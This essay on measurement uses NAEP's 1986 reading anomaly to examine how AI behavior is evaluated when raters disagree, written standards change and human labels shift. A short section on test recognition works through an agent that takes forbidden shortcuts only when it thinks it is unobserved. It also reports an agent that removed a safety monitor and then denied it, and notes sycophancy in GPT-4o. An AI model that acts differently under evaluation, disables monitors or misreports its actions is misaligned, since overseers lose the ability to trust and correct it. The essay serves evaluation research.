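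Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, first ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control. That left the many changes in how NAEP had given the test, whose effect they could not estimate from the existing data.

*The 1986 NAEP Design* (Messick, 1985) described some of the changes in advance. NAEP would test all ages in one spring period instead of at three points in the year, and it would cover four subjects. Many of the reading questions were the same as in 1984, but students saw them in a different context.

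#### Two explanations

The US Education Department appointed 15 experts to investigate. Rothman (1988), in *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design*, reports that students had taken the 1986 test 22 days earlier in the year than the 1984 one and had answered more background questions. The gap between strong and weak readers had also widened, which the staff's analysis of average scores had missed. The panel suggested that the changes had mainly hurt the weaker students. It also thought the 1984 scores might have been unusually high, because tougher graduation rules could have led more students to drop out, leaving a stronger group of 17-year-olds in school.

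One panelist, the Harvard reading researcher Jeanne Chall, disagreed. She argued that reading had really declined, partly because schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches the links between letters and sounds, and that this shift had hurt weak 9-year-old readers. The wider gap also fits her explanation. The panel's chairman, Edward Haertel, replied that curricula do not change fast enough to explain so large a fall in two years. His objection was reasonable, but it could not establish how much of the fall the new procedures had caused.

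#### Giving both versions at once

In 1988 NAEP gave both the 1984 and 1986 versions of the test. If the groups of students who took each version were comparable, a difference between the groups' average scores must come from the test, because both groups had the same schooling.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the average score was 290 on the old version of the test in 1984 and 278 on the new version in 1986. In 1988, the average is 290 on the old version and 280 on the new one. The new version lowers scores by 10 points, so the 1986 students would have averaged about 288 on the old one. Of the 12-point fall, 10 points come from the change in the test and 2 from the students. This assumes that the new version had the same effect in 1986 as in 1988.

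*The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990) concluded that the large declines probably reflected the changed context of the questions, according to *‘Anomaly’ in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* (Rothman, 1990). Average reading ability had fallen only slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986, and was back at its 1984 level by 1988.

Since 13-year-olds had originally seemed to improve, the new procedures apparently raised their scores while lowering those of the other two groups. A single correction for all students would therefore have been wrong. Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP again left the 1986 scores out of its report on trends. The researchers advised, "When measuring change, do not change the measure", and recommended that NAEP use new questions to track long-term trends only after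 including them in two consecutive assessments.

The statistical model behind such tests assumes that a student's chance of answering a question correctly does not depend on the question's position, the questions around it or the time allowed. NAEP's *Context Effects* acknowledges that these factors always have some effect. The effects matter most when measuring small changes over time, because an error of a few points can be as large as the change. Buros, a testing center, reviewed an unusual change in Florida third-graders' results in 2006 and found that the most likely cause was the position of the anchor questions in the test. It could not completely rule out other causes, including real learning.

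#### Keeping an old test alive

After 1986, NAEP split its assessment in two. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main assessment can change as teaching changes, while the long-term assessment keeps the same booklets and procedures. Running both costs more, and the long-term assessment measures what experts considered important in the mid-1980s. Their results can also differ. In one comparison, high school students' writing improved more on the main assessment than on the long-term one.

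When NAEP updated the long-term assessment in 2004, it gave the old and modified formats in the same year to measure the new format's effect before relying on it. The series has continued, and K-12 Dive (2026) reports that 13-year-olds in 2025 read no better than when it began more than five decades ago.

A question can stop measuring the same thing even when its wording stays the same. Kolen describes a science question about acid rain that NAEP used four times between 1978 and 1988. It became easier, probably because acid rain was in the news rather than because students knew more science. Other questions may become harder as their content becomes dated. Keeping the booklets the same prevents the kind of error that occurred in 1986, but NAEP still has to check whether individual questions have become easier or harder relative to the rest.

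## When people disagree about correct behavior

The experts who argued about NAEP's 1986 reading scores could at least agree on which answers were correct, but people who score AI systems often disagree about whether a joke is offensive, whether a chatbot should help with a risky request, or how much an agent may do without asking. If people dispute the reference behavior, which is the behavior an evaluator treats as correct, nobody can supply the equivalent of a certified weight.

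### Disagreement that is not error

When ten technicians weigh the same object and get ten different readings, the laboratory assumes that the object has one mass and that the differences are errors. Averaging more readings brings the result closer to the true value. Evaluators treat human labels the same way when they take a majority vote, usually among three to five raters.

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected enough ratings to study what such a vote hides. They had 123 raters in the United States, from several ethnic and age groups, rate the same 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria. In these conversations, people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as giving every conversation the same label. That left 104 ratings per conversation from people who had apparently taken the task seriously.

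On a standard measure of reliability, Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. On two other measures, including how many raters chose the most popular answer, white raters agreed more than the other groups and multiracial raters agreed less. If everyone had been aiming at the same answer and making random errors of the same size, the level of agreement should have been similar in every group.

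This is only indirect evidence of different values, because some groups may have been more careful than others, and only 13 of the raters were multiracial. Differences in the labels themselves are stronger evidence. Aroyo and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and colleagues, who found that African American and LGBTQ raters judged the toxicity of comments significantly differently from raters who belonged to neither group.

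Adding raters makes a label more consistent but doesn't resolve the disagreement. Suppose 40 percent of a population considers a conversation unsafe. A random panel of three will label it unsafe by majority vote 35 percent of the time, and a panel of 104 will do so less than 2 percent of the time. The larger panel nearly always labels the conversation safe, even though 40 percent of the population still considers it unsafe.

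The label also depends on who is on the panel. If 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another consider a conversation unsafe, a panel with equal numbers from each will split evenly on average. If 70 percent of the panel comes from the first group, the average share who consider it unsafe rises to 62 percent. A company that switches recruiting services can therefore change its reference labels even if nobody has changed their mind.

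#### Concepts with several meanings

In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Jacobs and Wallach distinguish what a concept means from whether an instrument captures that meaning, two questions that evaluators often conflate. They call fairness an essentially contested construct because people hold different and sometimes conflicting views of what it is. A better instrument can't resolve that disagreement.

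For example, one evaluator may call a hiring program fair if it accepts the same share of applicants from each group, while another may require it to be equally accurate for each group. If 50 percent of the applicants in one group are qualified and 30 percent in the other, a program that makes no mistakes meets the second definition but not the first. In 2025, Wallach and other researchers extended the argument to generative AI and recommended that evaluators write down their chosen definition before building a test, so that critics can challenge the definition and the test separately.

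A narrower definition removes some disagreement. One question in the DICES study was whether the chatbot had promoted a brand, a celebrity or a product, which leaves less room for opinion than asking whether an answer was "safe". But someone still has to decide whether promoting a brand makes an answer unsafe.

### Written standards that readers interpret differently

Developers try to settle such questions in writing. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. It combines a small set of hard rules with a larger set of defaults that users and outside developers can change.

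In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for places where the Model Spec was unclear. They generated more than 400,000 requests that force a model to choose between two worthwhile values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. The researchers collected answers from twelve models and noted where the models disagreed most. They then gave three judges the full spec and asked whether the answers of five OpenAI models complied with it.

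Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1 percent of 5,000 answers as violations or unclear cases. OpenAI's o3 flagged 35.5 percent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 36.5 percent. These shares and the agreement rate for each pair of judges also determine how the disagreements divide.

| Pair of judges | Only the first flagged | Only the second flagged | Total disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 | 22.5% | 9.9% | 32.5% |
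| Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.6% | 8.0% | 27.6% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.1% | 12.1% | 23.2% |

On average, o3 and Gemini were about equally strict, yet they disagreed on nearly a quarter of the answers. Correcting for strictness would not reduce that disagreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected it because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate.

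Some rules also conflict. All five OpenAI models failed the compliance check on 9.7 percent of the requests where they disagreed strongly with one another, compared with 0.7 percent of those where they largely agreed. In some of these cases, refusing violated the rule to assume users have good intentions, while helping violated a safety rule.

This happens less often in ordinary use than in the test, because the researchers designed the requests to be hard. Some of the disagreement could come from careless judges, although Zhang and colleagues checked the cases and attributed most of them to different readings of the text.

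This kind of ambiguity is partly fixable, since disagreement among judges shows where a rule needs a clearer definition or another example. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) compares the Spec to a constitution, which also needs rulings on cases its writers did not foresee. Adding detail to the rules helps, just as it helps to tell a laboratory how dry a powder should be before it is weighed. But no document can cover every request, and a new ruling can change what counts as correct.

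### When the standard changes

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec repeatedly since first publishing it in 2024. Most of the changes below come from its *Model Release Notes*.

| Date | Some of the changes |
|---|---|
| September 12, 2025 | New rules for agents; "safe completion" replaces the earlier style of refusal |
| October 27, 2025 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
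| December 18, 2025 | Principles for users aged 13 to 17 |
| August 18, 2026 | Guidance on false premises and on relationships with teenagers |
| October 29, 2026 | Reorganization around five values; most detailed style guidance retired |

The five values in the October revision of OpenAI's Model Spec are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI also added guidance on using past conversations and other context, and style should now adapt to what people prefer. A test that penalizes answers for breaking a retired style rule no longer measures compliance with the spec.

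It isn't obvious how much the intended behavior changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and considers them similar in philosophy and practice, but objects that some of the "style guidance" OpenAI removed, such as the sections asking the model to love humanity and be curious, was about more than style. OpenAI also lowered the authority of its rule on controlling side effects, so users can now override it. An evaluator would have to decide which of these changes require new labels.

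#### A judge that follows the new rule

Suppose a company uses a judge to score, from 0 to 1, how well its assistant handles requests that it shouldn't fully grant. Under the company's old rule, a flat refusal is correct. Under its new rule, modeled on safe completion, the assistant should explain the limit and offer whatever safe help it can. People labeled the company's 200 anchors under the old rule.

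| Stored answer | Number of anchors | Correct score, old rule | Correct score, new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 60 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Safe partial help | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Not affected by the rule | 120 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.84 | 0.70 |

The company gives the judge the new rule, and the judge applies it perfectly. The judge's average score on the anchors falls by 0.14. In Li's experiments, a shift of about this size triggered the anchor alarm within a few hundred answers, and the verdict here would be "judge". The next table shows the judge's average score minus the average label in each case.

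| | Anchors labeled under the old rule | Anchors labeled under the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Judge applies the old rule | 0 | +0.14 |
| Judge applies the new rule | −0.14 | 0 |

A judge that ignored the new rule would pass the check against the old labels. The alarm is still useful because it correctly shows that scores from before and after the revision are not comparable. But this isn't drift, because the company changed what it wanted to measure.

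Li concedes that the method assumes the human labels remain a valid reference. If the standard behind those labels changes, the anchors still show that the judge and the labels disagree, but until someone refreshes the anchors, that disagreement is weaker evidence that the judge has drifted.

The company can reduce the problem by relabeling the anchors before it changes the judge's instructions. It then knows that a judge following the new rule should score the old answers 0.14 lower. If the scores fall by 0.25 instead, the judge has become harsher than the new rule requires.

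### Human labels that move

People may not give the same answer twice, even without a written revision. In the Duke University study by Zhang and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested the Model Spec, 63 researchers rated one human-written idea twice, along with six AI-generated ideas each time. A person's rating of the repeated idea had to change by more than 4.4 points on a ten-point scale before Zhang's team could confidently distinguish a change of mind from ordinary inconsistency.

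The evidence that the group's standards shifted is weaker. The average rating of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no shift. The importance participants gave to originality, clarity and other criteria stayed stable.

Between the two rounds, the researchers tuned an AI system to the first ratings and used it to pick the ideas for the second round. The system's apparent improvement disappeared once they subtracted each person's change in rating for the repeated idea. They conclude that tuning a system to one snapshot of human opinion gives gains that don't last. However, the correction relies on a single idea per person, and its average has a standard error of about 0.28 points, enough to hide a small real gain.

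The Chatbot Arena votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed are much stronger evidence of a shift in human standards. Existing visitors became harsher, and new visitors arrived with higher standards than earlier ones had. People were 1.25 percentage points more likely to reject both answers on their first recorded vote for each month later they joined. Replacing old raters with new ones would therefore not restore the old standard.

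Rising standards can hide progress. Chen and colleagues estimate that a typical model on the site in August 2024 would score about 78 percent against a typical one from May 2023, where 50 percent would mean the two were equally good. Yet the share of votes rejecting both answers barely changed, from 19.4 percent in May 2023 to 20.6 percent in August 2024. A company that tracked only this share would have concluded that AI had not improved.

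#### Higher standards or sharper eyes

Chen and colleagues describe a voter as rejecting both answers when the better one falls below a threshold. Rejections can rise because the threshold has risen or because the voter has learned to notice flaws, so that the same answer now seems worse, and both changes produce the same votes.

If the threshold rose, the labels from 2023 and 2024 reflect different standards, and neither set is mistaken. If people became better at finding errors, the later labels are better measurements under the same standard, and evaluators should prefer them as a reference. Evaluators can't tell from the votes which happened, but they could find out more by asking raters to mark the specific errors they notice in old answers. If raters find real errors that earlier raters missed, at least some of the change comes from improved detection.

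Correcting for this shift with unchanged models puts old and new votes on one scale, but it doesn't establish which year's standard is better.

### Systems that recognize a test

An AI system may behave better when it recognizes a test, whereas a steel weight has the same mass whether or not anyone is weighing it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues tested whether models could tell test transcripts from real ones. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Today's models are much more capable, so 0.83 may well understate how accurately they can recognize a test.

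If an agent recognizes tests at a steady rate, the results will be too favorable, but an evaluator can still detect changes in its behavior. A rising rate is worse because it can look like improvement. Suppose an agent takes a forbidden shortcut in 10 percent of real tasks, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes half of the tests, the evaluator sees shortcuts in 5 percent of all tests. If its successor behaves the same way in real tasks but recognizes 90 percent of the tests, the evaluator sees shortcuts in only 1 percent.

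OpenAI's October revision addresses the problem with a rule that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real, even if a task shows signs of being a simulation or evaluation, unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise. Mowshowitz asks why the rule mentions only side effects and not all effects. The rule records what OpenAI wants, but evaluators still have to find out whether models follow it.

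An agent can also interfere with the measuring instrument. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a week before the revision, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

Stored answers avoid part of the problem because the system that wrote them is no longer running and can't react. The judge that scores them could still recognize them if its training data included the same items and labels. Evaluators who test live agents can copy tasks from ordinary work and compare the results with logs of the real tasks. A persistent gap would suggest that the agent recognizes the copies, although other differences in the setup could also cause it.

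### Detecting change without agreeing on what is right

People who disagree about correct behavior can still agree that a judge has changed. A laboratory can detect drift in its scale by reweighing a lump of brass of unknown mass, as long as that mass is stable. Similarly, people can detect a shift in a judge by having it score the same stored answers again, even if they dispute the right labels.

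Suppose a judge flagged 20 of 100 stored answers as unsafe last month, and today it flags those 20 and 15 more. Two groups of raters examine the additional 15. The first considers 12 of them unsafe, and the second only 3.

| Reference | New flags that are correct | New flags that are mistakes | Change in the judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 12 | 3 | +9 points |
| Second group | 3 | 12 | −9 points |

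Both groups can accept the count of 15 if repeated scoring doesn't produce changes that large by chance. The first group will call the change an improvement, and the second will call it a fault. More stored answers would make the count more precise but would not reduce their disagreement.

This reply answers much of the objection about disagreement, but even detecting change requires value judgments. Someone has to choose which answers to store and which qualities to score. OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o in 2025 missed its growing sycophancy because none of them measured it. Someone also has to decide how large a change must be before it matters, and people who bear different risks may choose different limits.

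Stable results can also be misleading. A judge that has always rated one dialect as rude will get the same result on every drift check. The people it misjudges need an outside reference to show that it was wrong from the start.

### Partial remedies

#### A reference set by convention

A group can agree on a reference without claiming it is the only correct one, as WHO's committee does with International Units. A published set of rules for AI behavior can work similarly, letting evaluators in different places score compliance with the same text and compare their results.

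The comparison with medicine is limited because the number of units assigned to an ampoule is arbitrary, whereas a rule on how an assistant should discuss abortion or religion favors some views over others. Agreeing on a rule makes the scores comparable, but it gives people who opposed the rule no reason to think it is right.

#### Separate references for different groups

An evaluator can instead score a judge against each group's labels and publish all the results. In the example above, this would show a gain of 9 points for one group and a loss of 9 for the other, where a pooled reference might show no change.

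This takes many raters. If a group is evenly divided about a conversation, the share of 104 raters who call it unsafe has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. With the 13 multiracial raters in the DICES study, the standard error is about 14 points. Averaging over 350 conversations removes some of this noise, but the same 13 people rated all of them, so their personal rating habits remain in the average.

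The choice of groups is another judgment. Aroyo and colleagues balanced their panel by ethnicity and age, and acknowledge that these categories simplify the population. Party or religion might matter more for conversations about politics. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so the group's majority label can misrepresent many of them.

Separate references are most useful when the product can behave differently for different people. If a user can choose how blunt an assistant should be, the evaluator can score its answers against that choice. But an agent deciding whether to report a suspected crime can't satisfy two groups that want opposite actions.

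#### Disagreement reported as uncertainty

Another option is to report how raters split instead of giving the conversation a single label. For example, the evaluator could report that 60 percent of 104 raters called a conversation unsafe, with a standard error of 4.8 points. The standard error describes how precisely the sample measures the split. With 400 raters it would fall to 2.4 points, but the split could stay at 60 to 40.

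Combining these figures into one uncertainty would be misleading. A laboratory's result of 100 g ± 0.1 mg means the true mass probably lies within that range. But if half the raters score an answer 1 and the other half 5, the average of 3 is a score nobody gave. A table or graph of the ratings is more informative than an average with an error bar.

Evaluators can also use the split among raters to decide which of a judge's verdicts to count as mistakes. A judge that accepts an answer that 95 percent of raters call unsafe has probably made an error. If raters are evenly divided, either verdict is defensible, and the evaluator can leave the answer out of the accuracy figure or report it separately.

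#### Two versions scored in parallel

When a written standard changes, an evaluator can score the same systems under both the old and new versions for a while, as NAEP did with its reading test in 1988. The compliance rates in the table are invented.

| | Old standard | New standard |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 80% | 70% |
| New system | 84% | 76% |

The full table shows that the new system scores higher than the old one under both standards, by 4 and 6 points, and that the revision lowers both systems' scores. Comparing only the old system's original score with the new system's latest one would show a fall from 80 to 76 percent. The same judge has to do all the scoring, or the effect of a change in the judge can't be separated from the effect of the change in the rules.

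OpenAI publishes dated versions of its document and a list of changes, so outsiders could do this. The company's chart of compliance over time scores older models against newer policies. OpenAI acknowledges that this accounts for some of the apparent improvement but calls the effect small. Also scoring each model under the rules in force at its release would show how small the effect is. The test suite that Guo and Wolfe released in March (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*, 2026) will also need new questions for the October version to measure the current standard.

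Parallel scoring works only when both standards apply to the same behavior. OpenAI retired most of its detailed style rules without writing a replacement for each, so an answer that broke a retired rule may have a score under the old standard but not under the new one.

### Who could set the reference

Developers set most of these references today. OpenAI defends this largely by pointing to its openness. Any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company collects public comments, and Constantin reports that it asked people where they disagree with the balance in the October version. A published rule lets outsiders tell whether a behavior they dislike is a fault or a deliberate choice. Developers also know what their models can do and can revise a bad rule quickly.

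The weakness is that the company being scored also writes the scoring rules. When training produces behavior that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI may change the behavior or the document. Changing the document is sensible if the rule was bad, but it also raises the compliance score without changing the model. A laboratory would have the same problem if it changed a weight's certificate whenever its balance gave a different reading. Published versions make such changes visible. Chan argues in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that developers should also report how they ensure that models follow the rules and how well they succeed.

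Users have a strong claim to decide what counts as correct behavior in matters that mainly affect them. Someone who wants harsh criticism of a poem is the best authority on whether the answer was too gentle. The claim is weaker when an answer could harm somebody else, and users may not later endorse what they want now. Under the October version, the model should raise such concerns without treating its prediction of what the user would eventually want as the user's decision.

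Experts can set references where the question is largely factual. A pharmacist's judgment of whether two drugs are dangerous together is a better reference than a majority vote of the public. In the DICES study, trust and safety experts also labeled all 350 conversations. But knowing how much harm an answer could do doesn't settle how much freedom to give up to prevent it.

The people an AI system affects could set the reference through surveys, panels or public deliberation. The argument for this is that they live with the consequences, even though many of them never use the system. A panel can also reveal objections that a company's staff would miss. But organizers have to decide whom to include, and a majority can outvote the minority that bears most of the harm. Raters who spend a minute on each conversation may change their answers after hearing other people's reasons.

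Elected governments can claim an authority that companies and panels lack, and they can enforce their decisions. In legal metrology, governments set the permissible error of a shop's scale because the seller could profit from an inaccurate one. Similar reasoning supports public rules where a developer's interests conflict with other people's. The objections are that laws differ between countries, change slowly and leave most everyday behavior unregulated. A government could also use its control over what AI systems may say to suppress critics.

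Some people would leave more of the judgment to the AI system, since a capable model might handle unforeseen cases better than a list of rules. OpenAI replies that intelligence alone does not determine which trade-offs to make, and that people would have nothing specific to debate if the only rule were to be helpful and safe. It would also create a problem for measurement, because if a model's own judgment defines correct behavior, nobody can use that definition to detect a change in that judgment.

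These claims apply to different decisions, so a single product may need several references. A medical assistant could follow expert guidance on drug warnings, the law on privacy, and the user's wishes on tone. An independent organization could keep the stored answers and publish scores against each reference, which would separate measurement from rule-setting. It would still have to justify its choice of references.
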